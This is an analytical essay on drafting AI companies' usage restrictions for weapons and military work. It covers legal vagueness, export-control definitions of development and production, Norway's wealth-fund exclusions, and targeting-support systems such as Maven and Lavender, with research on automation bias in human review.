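The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that some uncertainty was unavoidable in any general rule, and called this open texture. A word has a core of clear cases and an edge where competent speakers disagree. His best-known example, from 1958, was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Similarly, dropping a bomb on a crowd is clearly "harm", but jamming an ambulance's radio along with the enemy's is a less clear case.

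Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but a ban on vehicles in the park may not have been meant to prevent a memorial. An AI company faces the same difficulty when a museum asks for help describing how a bomb fuse worked.

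A drafter can respond to uncertainty with a precise rule, such as a speed limit, or a broad standard, such as a duty to drive safely. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), explained the choice largely by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide most of this in advance when they write a rule, while a standard leaves people to predict what a judge will decide and the judge to work it out afterwards. Rules are therefore better suited to situations that come up often.

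Suppose a company can write a standard for $5,000 but must pay a reviewer $10 to apply it to each request. A detailed rule costs $50,000 to write and $1 per request to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 5,000 requests, which a popular model may receive within minutes. The standard would be cheaper for reviewing a few large government contracts a year.

People can work around precise rules. If a rule bans software that "releases munitions", a user can ask for software that opens a latch above a chosen point. A vaguer ban on "dangerous software" is harder to evade, but a farmer who wants to drop seed from a drone can't tell whether the company will allow it.

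American policy on risky biological research now combines a list of outcomes, which works like a rule, with a test of consequences, which works like a standard. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that a policy released on 28 July replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on what the research could lead to. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, work counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of several listed outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

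Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including undermining vaccines or immunity. An anthrax strain that defeats the vaccine would fit that description even if its makers only wanted to test the vaccine. Whether the project counted as dangerous would then depend on an official's judgment of its possible consequences. Infection Control Today (2026) reports a concern that the restrictions could instead leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

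### How law manages with vague words

Lawyers might reasonably find this section too pessimistic. Courts decide every day whether a driver took "reasonable care", and most drivers meet that standard without a definition. The law makes vague words workable by giving examples, setting presumptions and naming who decides. A company can do the same in its AI use restrictions.

A company can settle uncertain cases by publishing examples. If it publishes its answer about the museum's bomb fuse, other museums with a similar question won't have to guess whether their request is allowed.

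A presumption gives a default answer and states what would change it. Tucker quotes an example from Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran a biological threat programme at the Department of Homeland Security. Parker said his programme would not make germs more dangerous just to explore what might happen, but might do so if validated information indicated that someone else already had and that American defences might be vulnerable. This presumption is easier to apply than a promise to do only defensive work, because a reviewer can ask to see the information.

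A named decision-maker settles the cases that a definition leaves unclear. Clarke relied heavily on this in 2001, citing legal reviews, consultations between agencies and briefings to Congress. But the reviewers worked for the government whose projects they were judging, and outsiders could not read their reasons. Tucker adds that some classified biodefence work in the Clinton years was done without the full knowledge of the National Security Council staff. Court rulings make vague words clearer over time because people can read and dispute the rulings. A company that decides borderline cases privately may be consistent, but its customers will still have to guess what it allows.

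### Replacing the words with something observable

In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) propose keeping the biological convention's definition but no longer trying to prove intent directly. Instead, assessors would rate each facility from 1 to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Warning signs include unexplained stocks of dangerous germs, missing safety plans and refusal to allow audits. They could average the scores, and a facility in the worst tier could face a formal investigation.

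Judging a facility by its visible conduct rather than its intentions is a good idea, but averaging the scores is a poor way to do it. A facility that scores 4 for technical risk and 1 for everything else averages 1.75, close to the tier for research that is probably peaceful but has inconsistent safety practices. A company that borrows this method should let a single serious sign trigger a review.

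The non-governmental organisations' draft code takes a similar approach to individual experiments. It would ban creating new germs for threat assessment, even by changing one gene, and would restrict the spraying of live agents to small, fully enclosed laboratory equipment. An inspector could check compliance with both rules without knowing the experiment's purpose.

For an AI use restriction, a drafter could make replacements like these:

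- **Instead of "harmful military software":** software that performs a weapon function, such as aiming or release. This covers lawful harm as well as unlawful harm, and doesn't require a forecast.
- **Instead of "except for defensive weapons":** except for software that can engage only missiles and other munitions in flight. A reviewer can check which targets the program accepts, so the exception would not cover software for firing an SM-6 at a ship.
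- **Instead of "offensive operations":** plans to send armed forces or weapons across an international border. For computer networks, the equivalent is entering a system without its owner's permission.
- **Instead of "offensive biological research":** work that would make a germ deadlier, easier to spread or resistant to a vaccine, whatever the reason for it. A named reviewer can then grant exceptions for vaccine research.

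These replacements are easier to apply because they don't depend on who is in the right. The rule about borders, for example, treats Ukraine's advance into Kursk the same way as Russia's invasion. A company that wants to help one of those armies and not the other should name the governments it will serve, because the word "offensive" doesn't distinguish between them.

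## Deciding which stages of a weapon's life count as development

A rule restricting weapons work needs to specify which activities it covers, as well as what counts as a weapon. Engineers can design a missile, test it, manufacture it, fit it to ships, maintain it for thirty years and train sailors to fire it. A ban on "developing weapons" plainly covers the design, but it is much less clear which of the other activities it covers.

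A language model can help with all of them, because every stage produces documents, code and data.

| Stage | What a model can contribute | For covering it | Against covering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Explain or extend the physics of shock waves | Later weapons may draw on it | Nobody has a weapon in mind, and universities teach most of it |
| Applied research | Compare materials for a missile's nose cone | The researchers already have a weapon as their goal | Spacecraft need the same materials |
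| Design | Turn requirements into calculations, drawings and code | It fixes what the weapon can do | It includes safety features, such as a lock that prevents accidental firing |
| Components | Write a fuze's software or specify a part | One difficult part can hold up a whole weapon | Screws and batteries are components too |
| Simulation | Write and run models of flight or blast | It replaces expensive trials | Architects use blast models to protect buildings |
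| Prototype testing | Plan trials and find the cause of failures | It turns a drawing into a weapon that works | It also reveals dangers to troops and bystanders |
| Production | Program machine tools and plan an assembly line | It determines how many weapons exist | Much of it is ordinary factory work |
| Integration on a platform | Connect a weapon to a vehicle's power, sensors and controls | It can arm a civilian machine without any new design | Vehicles also need radios and seats connected |
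| Operator training | Write lessons and simulator exercises | An untrained crew gets little from a weapon | Crews also learn safe handling and the law of war |
| Operation | Calculate an aim point or answer a crew's questions | It is the stage closest to killing | It is use, which a separate clause can handle better |
| Repair | Diagnose faults and write manuals | It keeps weapons available for decades | It adds no new ability and prevents accidents |
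| Upgrade | Rewrite software or add a sensor | It can turn an old weapon into a new one | Some updates only close security holes |
| Sale | Draft tenders, brochures and export forms | It puts weapons in new hands | Export forms help governments control the trade |
| Disposal | Plan dismantling and keep track of stocks | Dismantling instructions can reveal a design | It leaves fewer weapons in the world |

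Few projects go through these stages in order. Engineers redesign a part after a failed test, and a software team may design, test and release something new every week. A rule should therefore name activities instead of phases. A reviewer can recognise a request to analyse a missile test, but would have to know the whole project to tell whether the work comes "before production".

### Where research becomes development

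American arms-export rules distinguish basic research from applied research by its purpose. According to eCFR's *§ 120.43 Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*, basic research is meant to improve understanding "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", while applied research is meant to find the means to meet "a recognized and specific need".

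The Pentagon uses nearly the same definitions for the first two of the eight categories in its research budget. The next three cover advanced technology, then components and prototypes, then complete systems. The sixth covers support such as test ranges, the seventh covers upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production, and the eighth covers software. These categories help Congress track spending, but they don't identify weapons work, because an improved field hospital can go through the same stages as an improved bomb.

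The case for leaving basic research unrestricted is strong. A company that refused to discuss shock waves would turn away astronomers and mining engineers, and a weapons laboratory could find most of the same material in a library. The source of funding shouldn't change this. The Pentagon pays for a good deal of university mathematics, presumably hoping to use some of it eventually, but its funding doesn't make the mathematics any more of a weapon.

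Applied research needs more care, because the American definition of it includes designing, developing and improving prototypes. If a company banned weapons development "except for research", a laboratory could build a working missile seeker and truthfully call the project applied research. Exempting only basic research avoids this.

### Where development stops

Under the same export rules, development covers "all stages prior to serial production". That includes design, assembling and testing prototypes, trial production runs, and changes to an existing design. Serial production means making many copies of an approved, standard design.

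Other American departments use the same core definition but treat changes differently. The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, and the definition in its Bureau of Industry and Security's *specially designed decision tool glossary* does not mention modification. A Treasury rule on American investment in certain foreign technologies counts a change only if it is a "substantive modification", according to the copy of *§ 850.211* on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade regulations. The State Department's arms rules set no such threshold, so even a small design change counts. The Treasury wording is probably the most sensible of the three for a company's policy, because correcting a label on a circuit diagram would not count as weapons development.

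If a company borrowed this definition and banned only development, its model could not help build one prototype missile but could help build ten thousand finished ones. Export law avoids this gap by also controlling production, which the eCFR defines to include manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. Testing and integration design can count as either development or production, depending on when they happen. For example, test-firing a prototype is development, but test-firing a sample from the assembly line is production. A company that bans both does not have to work out which one a customer is doing.

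Software fits this sequence badly. Serial production of a guidance program consists of copying a file, so almost all the skilled work happens before production or in later changes. The Pentagon's eighth budget category lets selected programmes develop, buy and maintain software from the same funds, so that managers don't have to decide whether each update is research or maintenance.

### When a repair becomes an upgrade

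A rule that covers only work done before a weapon leaves the factory misses decades of later engineering, but extending it to every later change would restrict replacing a fan belt as strictly as fitting a new warhead.

American law mostly separates development from production and maintenance by whether performance changes. Under the export rules, a product already in production remains in production if engineers only make it cheaper, more reliable or easier to maintain, and even if they add "feature enhancements". A new version that changes "basic performance or capability" is in development until it enters production itself. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.45* applies a similar test to work in the field, where routine maintenance includes upgrades that improve only reliability or ease of repair. A statute on the military's large repair depots, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2460*, excludes the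 purchase of major upgrades meant to "improve program performance" from its definition of depot maintenance.

Under this test, replacing a missile's obsolete chip with one that does the same job is a repair, while fitting a seeker that can follow a moving target is an upgrade. Fixing a crash in a targeting program would be a repair, and adding the ability to recognise another type of tank would be an upgrade.

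The test's weakness is that making weapons more reliable also makes an army stronger. If only 60 of an army's 100 missiles would work when fired, and engineers raise that to 90, the army gains as much as it would from buying 50 more of the old missiles, yet the work counts as maintenance. Export officials can accept this because they still control much of the repair work, but an AI company that exempts repair gives up all control over it.

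A stricter test would let the model help restore a weapon to its documented specification but not exceed it. If the army's missiles once worked 90 times in 100 and have since corroded, the engineers are repairing them, but if the missiles never worked more than 60 times in 100, the engineers are improving them. The reviewer can ask for the specification, which is easier than judging what counts as basic performance.

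Whether a company should allow even repair depends on why it objects to weapons work. If it doesn't want to add to what armies can do, repair is acceptable. If it doesn't want to help anyone fire a missile, repairing one is as objectionable as building one. The case for exempting repair is still strong, because neglected explosives and faulty safety catches kill the people who handle them.

### What the longest lists of verbs cover

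Export law also controls help given to foreigners. eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* lists fifteen activities, including design, engineering, assembly, testing, repair, operation, destruction and use, and counts training as assistance with any of them. The list covers almost every stage of a weapon's life, so a drafter might be tempted to copy it.

The broad list of fifteen activities works in export law because it usually leads to a request for permission, which officials can grant. It also covers only assistance to foreign persons, so an American firm that repairs an American tank for the American army performs no defence service. There are exceptions too. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 124.2*, for example, a firm needs no technical assistance agreement to teach a customer the basic operation and maintenance of equipment it has lawfully exported, though this exception does not extend to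 intermediate and depot-level maintenance. An AI company that prohibited all fifteen activities would have an equally broad rule without the permissions that make that breadth tolerable.

Disarmament treaties cover a similar range of activities in far fewer words. The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty forbid their members to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer the weapons, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. Neither list mentions training or repair, but an instructor who teaches soldiers to lay anti-personnel mines is plainly assisting their use, and a technician who services another country's stockpile is probably assisting its retention.

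It is not obvious how far "assist" extends. Members of the cluster munitions treaty disagree about whether a bank assists production when it invests in a manufacturer. The treaty also has an article that lets members take part in military operations with countries outside it, even if those countries use cluster munitions. Without that article, an officer on a joint staff could break the treaty by helping to plan an ally's campaign.

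A verb as broad as "assist" is acceptable in these treaties because each covers one narrow class of weapon that its members want to eliminate. It would also suit an AI company's clause on biological or chemical weapons. In a clause on all weapons, it would be unclear whether "assist" covered routine work for an army that has nothing to do with weapons, such as translating a menu.

The treaties require members to destroy their stocks, while American export rules control help with destroying weapons. The landmine treaty also lets members keep a few mines to develop and teach ways of finding and clearing them. The export rules cover destruction because they protect technical knowledge, and someone who knows how to take a weapon apart has learned something about how to build it. A company that wants fewer weapons should follow the treaties and exempt disposal and mine clearance. It might exclude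 nuclear warheads from the exemption, because few people outside a government have a legitimate need to dismantle one, and the American statute that OpenJurist reproduces places a warhead's retirement in the same supervised sequence as its study, development and production.

### Norway's search for "key components"

As an investor, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, has faced much the same drafting problem. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund's ethics rules apply to companies that make nuclear weapons, several other kinds of weapon that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles" in normal use, or "key components" for any of these. An independent Council on Ethics identifies these companies.

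The Council on Ethics struggled greatly with the word "key". *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that nuclear weapons contain hundreds of components, all of them necessary and tailored to the purpose. Excluding every manufacturer would have been a sweeping measure and very hard to carry out, so in 2017 the Council hired a nuclear weapons expert to advise it.

A ban on "components" without the word "key" is a common drafting error, and a worse one than the Council faced. It covers the screws in a missile's casing, and therefore the firm that makes them, even though the same screws are used in washing machines. American export law excludes ordinary screws from its "specially designed" entries, but the Norwegian experience suggests that excluding them is easier than deciding which of the hundreds of remaining tailored parts matter. For most conventional arms, an AI company can treat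 a part as key if it performs a weapon function.

A ban on "design" has the opposite problem, because it doesn't cover the people who put finished parts together. According to The Independent's *World's largest wealth fund pulls out of BAE systems over nuclear weapons*, the British arms company BAE Systems stated on its website that "we do not provide or manufacture nuclear weapons". But in 2015 it had signed an eight-year contract to maintain and upgrade American nuclear missile systems. The Council on Ethics (2018) described BAE as the contractor responsible for systems engineering and integration on two missile programmes. BAE also handled testing, logistics support and programme management.

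The Council advised the fund to exclude BAE. It reasoned that a company can produce or upgrade something that others have developed, and that BAE's engineering gave it a key role in doing so. This stretches the word "component", since integration is a service rather than a physical part. The conclusion still seems right, because a missile's parts don't form a working missile until someone integrates them. A drafter can avoid this problem by including "integrate" in the rule.

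Until 2021, the Council on Ethics did not consider making the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons sufficient grounds for exclusion. A revision that year specified that the rule should cover delivery systems, which in practice meant submarines able to carry nuclear weapons. According to *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*, from Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, the changes also brought weapon development under the rule. In September 2024 the fund's manager, Norway's central bank, followed the Council's advice and excluded the American company General Dynamics for its part in building strategic submarines.

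On 7 November 2025 the Norwegian Ministry of Finance suspended the Council's power to recommend exclusions. The ministry's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) still refer to companies that "develop or produce" the listed weapons or their key components, but the Council now only reports such companies to the bank, which may raise the matter with them, vote its shares or sell them. The Council's risk assessments are no longer public, so outsiders can't see how it applies the wording to new cases.

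On 15 October 2026 a government-appointed committee proposed an exception to the fund's ban on investing in makers of nuclear weapons. It would cover companies based in a nuclear-armed state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is allied with Norway. The exception would readmit companies from the United States, Britain and France, according to *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* by ICAN, which campaigns to abolish the weapons. Svein Gjedrem, the committee's chair, argued that producing nuclear weapons within the treaty is ethical because it protects Norway. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, thought it paradoxical to shun companies on which the country's security may depend. The ministry plans a public consultation before parliament considers the matter.

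Gjedrem's argument has some force, since Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent. But the proposed exception for allies would make the rule depend on where a weapon's maker is based, since a British warhead and a Russian one go through the same stages and contain similar components. An AI company can make the same choice through a government exception. It shouldn't quietly read "development" more narrowly for customers it likes, because every other customer could then rely on the narrower reading.

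### One drone in eleven requests

Suppose a company is building a small reusable drone that drops a grenade-sized bomb on parked vehicles. Its engineers bring eleven tasks to an AI model. The narrow and middle rules below use the combined definition of a weapon, so they cover the whole bomb but only the drone's weapon functions.

- **Narrow rule:** the model may not help design a weapon or a weapon function.
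- **Middle rule:** the model may not help design, develop, test, produce, integrate or upgrade a weapon or a weapon function.
- **Broad rule:** the model may not help at any stage with a weapon, or with any part of a vehicle that carries one.

| Task | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model how long the drone's battery lasts in the cold | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Keep the drone stable in wind | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
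| Compress the video it sends to the pilot | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Detect vehicles in the video | Unclear | Unclear | Barred |
| Design the mechanism that releases the bomb | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Design the bomb's fuze | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Simulate how far the bomb's fragments fly | Unclear | Barred | Barred |
| Fit a finished release mechanism to a finished drone | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
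| Analyse test data to find out why bombs miss | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Write a manual for repairing the drone | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Fill in the export forms | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

Of the eleven tasks, only the release mechanism and the fuze get the same answer under all three rules. Seven are allowed under the narrow rule but barred under the broad one, and the other two go from unclear to barred.

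The narrow rule gives some odd results. It stops the model from designing a release mechanism, but if the company buys one, the model can help wire it to the autopilot and then work out why the bombs land ten metres left of the target. The model has then helped produce an accurate armed drone without designing any weapon function, which is BAE's position on a smaller scale.

The middle rule bars the fitting and the test analysis, which the narrow rule allows. It also bars the simulation, which the narrow rule treats as design work if the engineers use it to reshape the bomb's casing, but not if they only want to know how far away the pilot should stand. The middle rule counts a simulated explosion as a test of the bomb in either case, so it blocks the safety calculation even though the pilot's safety distance is worth knowing. A company could exempt calculations of safety distances for its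 customer's own staff, but the same figures would show how far the bomb can injure anyone else.

Adding more verbs to the restriction doesn't settle whether it covers vehicle detection. Everyone agrees that the engineers are designing something, but they dispute whether software that draws a box around each lorry helps a pilot to look or helps to aim a bomb. Asking where the output goes partly resolves this. Software that feeds the release mechanism is part of aiming. If the output goes only to a screen, the question becomes one about targeting support, which needs its own clause.

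The broad rule changes six more answers, so every request is refused. A company that wants this result could refuse all work on armed drones without considering stages. The problem with the rule is that four of the requests (battery, stability, video compression and vehicle detection) could have come word for word from a maker of farm drones. An engineer who honestly mentions the bomb would be refused help that they could probably get by leaving it out.

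Anthropic's current weapons clause gives nearly the same results as the middle rule on these tasks. It is stricter on vehicle detection because it names targeting software, although the company would have to decide whether a box on a pilot's screen counts as targeting.

Of the three rules, the middle one best suits a company that objects to making weapons but accepts other military work. It should explicitly exempt basic research, repair to the original specification, disposal, and export-control paperwork. Operating a weapon needs a separate clause, because none of the middle rule's verbs covers a crew that uses the model to aim.

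The strongest objection to the middle rule is that work on the battery can extend the drone's range without changing any weapon function. If the drone flies at 15 metres a second and the model helps extend its flight time from 20 minutes to 30, it can drop its bomb 13.5 kilometres away and return, rather than 9. People who live between those two distances are now within range. A company that can't accept that has to adopt the broad rule or turn the customer away.

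## Placing intelligence analysis and targeting support

Military intelligence work constantly raises the question of whether software is helping people observe an enemy or target it. An analyst who translates an intercepted phone call may learn how an enemy brigade buys its diesel or where its commander will sleep that night.

Much of the software used for intelligence analysis and targeting support consists of decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations and leave the decision to them. Company limits on autonomous weapons rarely apply to these systems, because a person still approves each strike. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, suspected that Anthropic's limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" covered few or no real cases, since the military wasn't using fully autonomous weapons. A company that will help with intelligence but doesn't want to help choose targets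 therefore needs a separate rule, and to write it, the company has to know how armed forces choose targets.

### From finding a target to striking it

American forces choose targets in two ways, and the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting* gives each its own chapter. Staff use deliberate targeting for things they can plan to attack in advance, such as a bridge or an airfield, and dynamic targeting for things that turn up during an operation, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel.

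Dynamic targeting has six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that "engage" and "assess" were added to the slogan later. The example below shows the steps for a crew hunting a launcher mounted on a lorry.

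| Step | What people do | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice signs that a launcher may be in the area | Translate intercepted calls and summarise reports |
| Fix | Confirm that it is a launcher and work out exactly where it is | Fuse reports, meaning combine what several sources say about one object |
| Track | Keep watch on it as it moves | Match new sightings to old ones and predict its route |
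| Target | Choose a weapon, check the law and the risk to civilians, and get approval | Nominate or rank targets, match weapons to them, and draft the legal note |
| Engage | Give the order and fire | Write the order or, without a person, send it |
| Assess | Find out what the strike did and whether to repeat it | Compare images from before and after, and draft the damage report |

The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* notes that the kill chain's steps also apply to airdrops and information operations. A rule that banned all help with "the kill chain" would therefore stop a model from helping to airdrop supplies to a stranded unit.

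Deliberate targeting is slower and involves more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays a description of the process by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the targets to available munitions. A lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to the units carrying it out.

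A model can help with the paperwork at every stage, but drafters can misjudge what a restriction covers because "target" has more than one meaning. In the kill chain, "target" is the fourth step. In deliberate targeting, staff call a building a target as soon as it enters the database, even if no one ever attacks it. A ban on "work on targets" could therefore cover a summary of an old file about a power station. If the ban instead names "the targeting step", it could miss years of work on deciding what to bomb.

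### What Maven does

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built after Google left Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how people use it. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each. The user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

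Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving the detections between them by hand. An assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison may overstate the software's benefit, since an exercise has no real civilians or enemy, but even a far smaller reduction in staff would explain why the military wants it.

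Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

Language models let these users ask questions about the data in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of detections. Claude was the model behind these features until the 2026 dispute. Palantir lists "battlespace management" among Maven's basic capabilities, and Anthropic's public policy prohibits "battlefield management". Claude's use in Maven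 therefore depended on the separate terms that Anthropic had agreed for the military.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that included bombing several sites in Caracas. They used Claude through Palantir, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) adds that they used it during the operation as well as to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence, but the public evidence is equally consistent with Claude summarising radio messages or helping to pick what to bomb.

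More is known about Iran, where the American campaign began on 28 February. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Stanley's count, 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Accounts of Claude's part in this differ:

- Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and battle simulations.
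- The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. It adds the Guardian's report that the system also recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes.
- A source told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting.
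- Defense One reports that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly, but helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and gives the operator a simpler way to use them.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the most alarming one describes Maven as a whole. An officer might type a request for the missile batteries near the coast, most dangerous first. Claude could turn the request into a database query, another module could rank the results, and Claude could write up the answer. The officer would then have a ranked target list from a conversation with Claude, although Claude arguably hadn't ranked anything. A company's rule should cover the result the user receives, whichever part of the system computes it.

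Defense One also points out that much of Maven predates large language models, and concludes that Claude was an add-on. If so, a refusal by Anthropic would have slowed the targeting without stopping it. That weakens the case that a company's limits on use would have prevented particular strikes, but a company that wants no part in choosing strikes would still have the same reason to refuse.

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed schoolchildren. Reported death tolls range from 165, the state media figure cited by The Decoder, to "nearly 200" in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. At some point between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between them, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

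Nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake. American officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed human error, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). RUSI, a British defence think tank, also blames people, though it thinks AI tools almost certainly helped with tracking, modelling or choosing the weapon. Defense One argues that Maven let the process move faster than people could check it.

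The speed argument is plausible, but Minab is weak evidence for it, because slow targeting produces the same kind of error. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after CIA officers working without AI relied on outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. A fast system is dangerous because it can turn many more old records into strikes before anyone notices that the records are wrong.

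### Lavender and the arithmetic of error

The most detailed public account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. After a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time, officers had permission to adopt its lists. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

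The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, or 3,700. That sum assumes several things:

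- The 10% is the share of marked people who were not militants. It can't be the share of all civilians whom the system marked by mistake. If Lavender had assessed 500,000 civilian men and wrongly marked a tenth of them, it would have produced 50,000 false names, which is more than the whole list.
- The sample of several hundred names represented the rest of the list, including names that the system added later or with less confidence.
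- Everyone agreed on who counted as a militant. A stricter definition would raise the number of errors.
- Reviewers removed none of the mistakes.

The result is not a count of the dead either, because Israel didn't attack everyone on the list, and a strike on one person often killed others.

The last assumption may be roughly right if 20 seconds was typical. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Checking that a target is male catches women the system marked by mistake, but not men who share a militant's name or have inherited his phone.

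Scientific American quotes Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who worries about such systems even though a human operator approves the strikes. "You've automated, essentially, the targeting element," he said, although this falls outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. The article also raises the possibility that Claude could be doing something similar inside Palantir's systems, and that no one at Anthropic could say where analysis ends and targeting begins.

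### How well people review a machine's recommendations

Requiring human approval protects people only if reviewers notice mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

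Rare errors are especially hard to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Target review may work the same way. If a model improves until only one nomination in a hundred is wrong, reviewers may miss a larger share of the wrong ones.

Familiarity with AI helps, but not at every level. In 2024 Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least AI experience tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

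None of these experiments involved officers approving real strikes. Officers have more training and far more reason to be careful than the participants did, but they also work under pressure, sometimes at night and for weeks on end. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality". David Leslie, an ethicist quoted by The Decoder, warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a strike because a machine has done the thinking.

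Staffing also limits how much review is possible. If 20 people worked 12 hours each and did nothing but check targets, 1,000 targets in a day would get about 14 minutes each. The Pentagon hasn't published its staffing for Iran, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, so this is not an estimate of what happened. But a military that cuts a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 can give each target the same scrutiny as before only if it strikes far fewer of them.

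### Tests for a cut-off

A simple rule would let the model describe the enemy but not pick out a specific person or place for attack. For example, the model could explain how a missile brigade usually hides its launchers but could not propose a particular barn as a target. This rule is attractive because reviewers can apply it to a single request.

Names and places alone are not a reliable sign, however, because ordinary intelligence reports are full of them. A translated phone call may mention an address, and a "no strike" list consists entirely of specific places. The rule therefore has to include the words "for attack", which makes it depend on purpose again, and a user can ask for "locations of interest" and attack them later. A request for very precise coordinates is a useful clue, since a guided weapon may need a position accurate to within a few metres, while an analyst writing about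 a brigade's habits can use just the name of a village.

The company could instead count the steps that remain before anyone uses force. Many people and decisions normally follow translation, whereas few follow the choice of a weapon. This approach matches most people's sense of responsibility. It also explains why damage assessment may still matter even though it comes after a strike, since it can be the first step of another attack. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes.

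Counting the steps between a detection and a strike works badly when software removes steps. The same detection that once passed through eight or nine systems can now lead to a strike from one screen. A long process may not protect anyone either, because a later step is a safeguard only if somebody in it checks the facts again. The record that wrongly classed the Minab school as military had been in the database for years, and none of the later steps corrected it.

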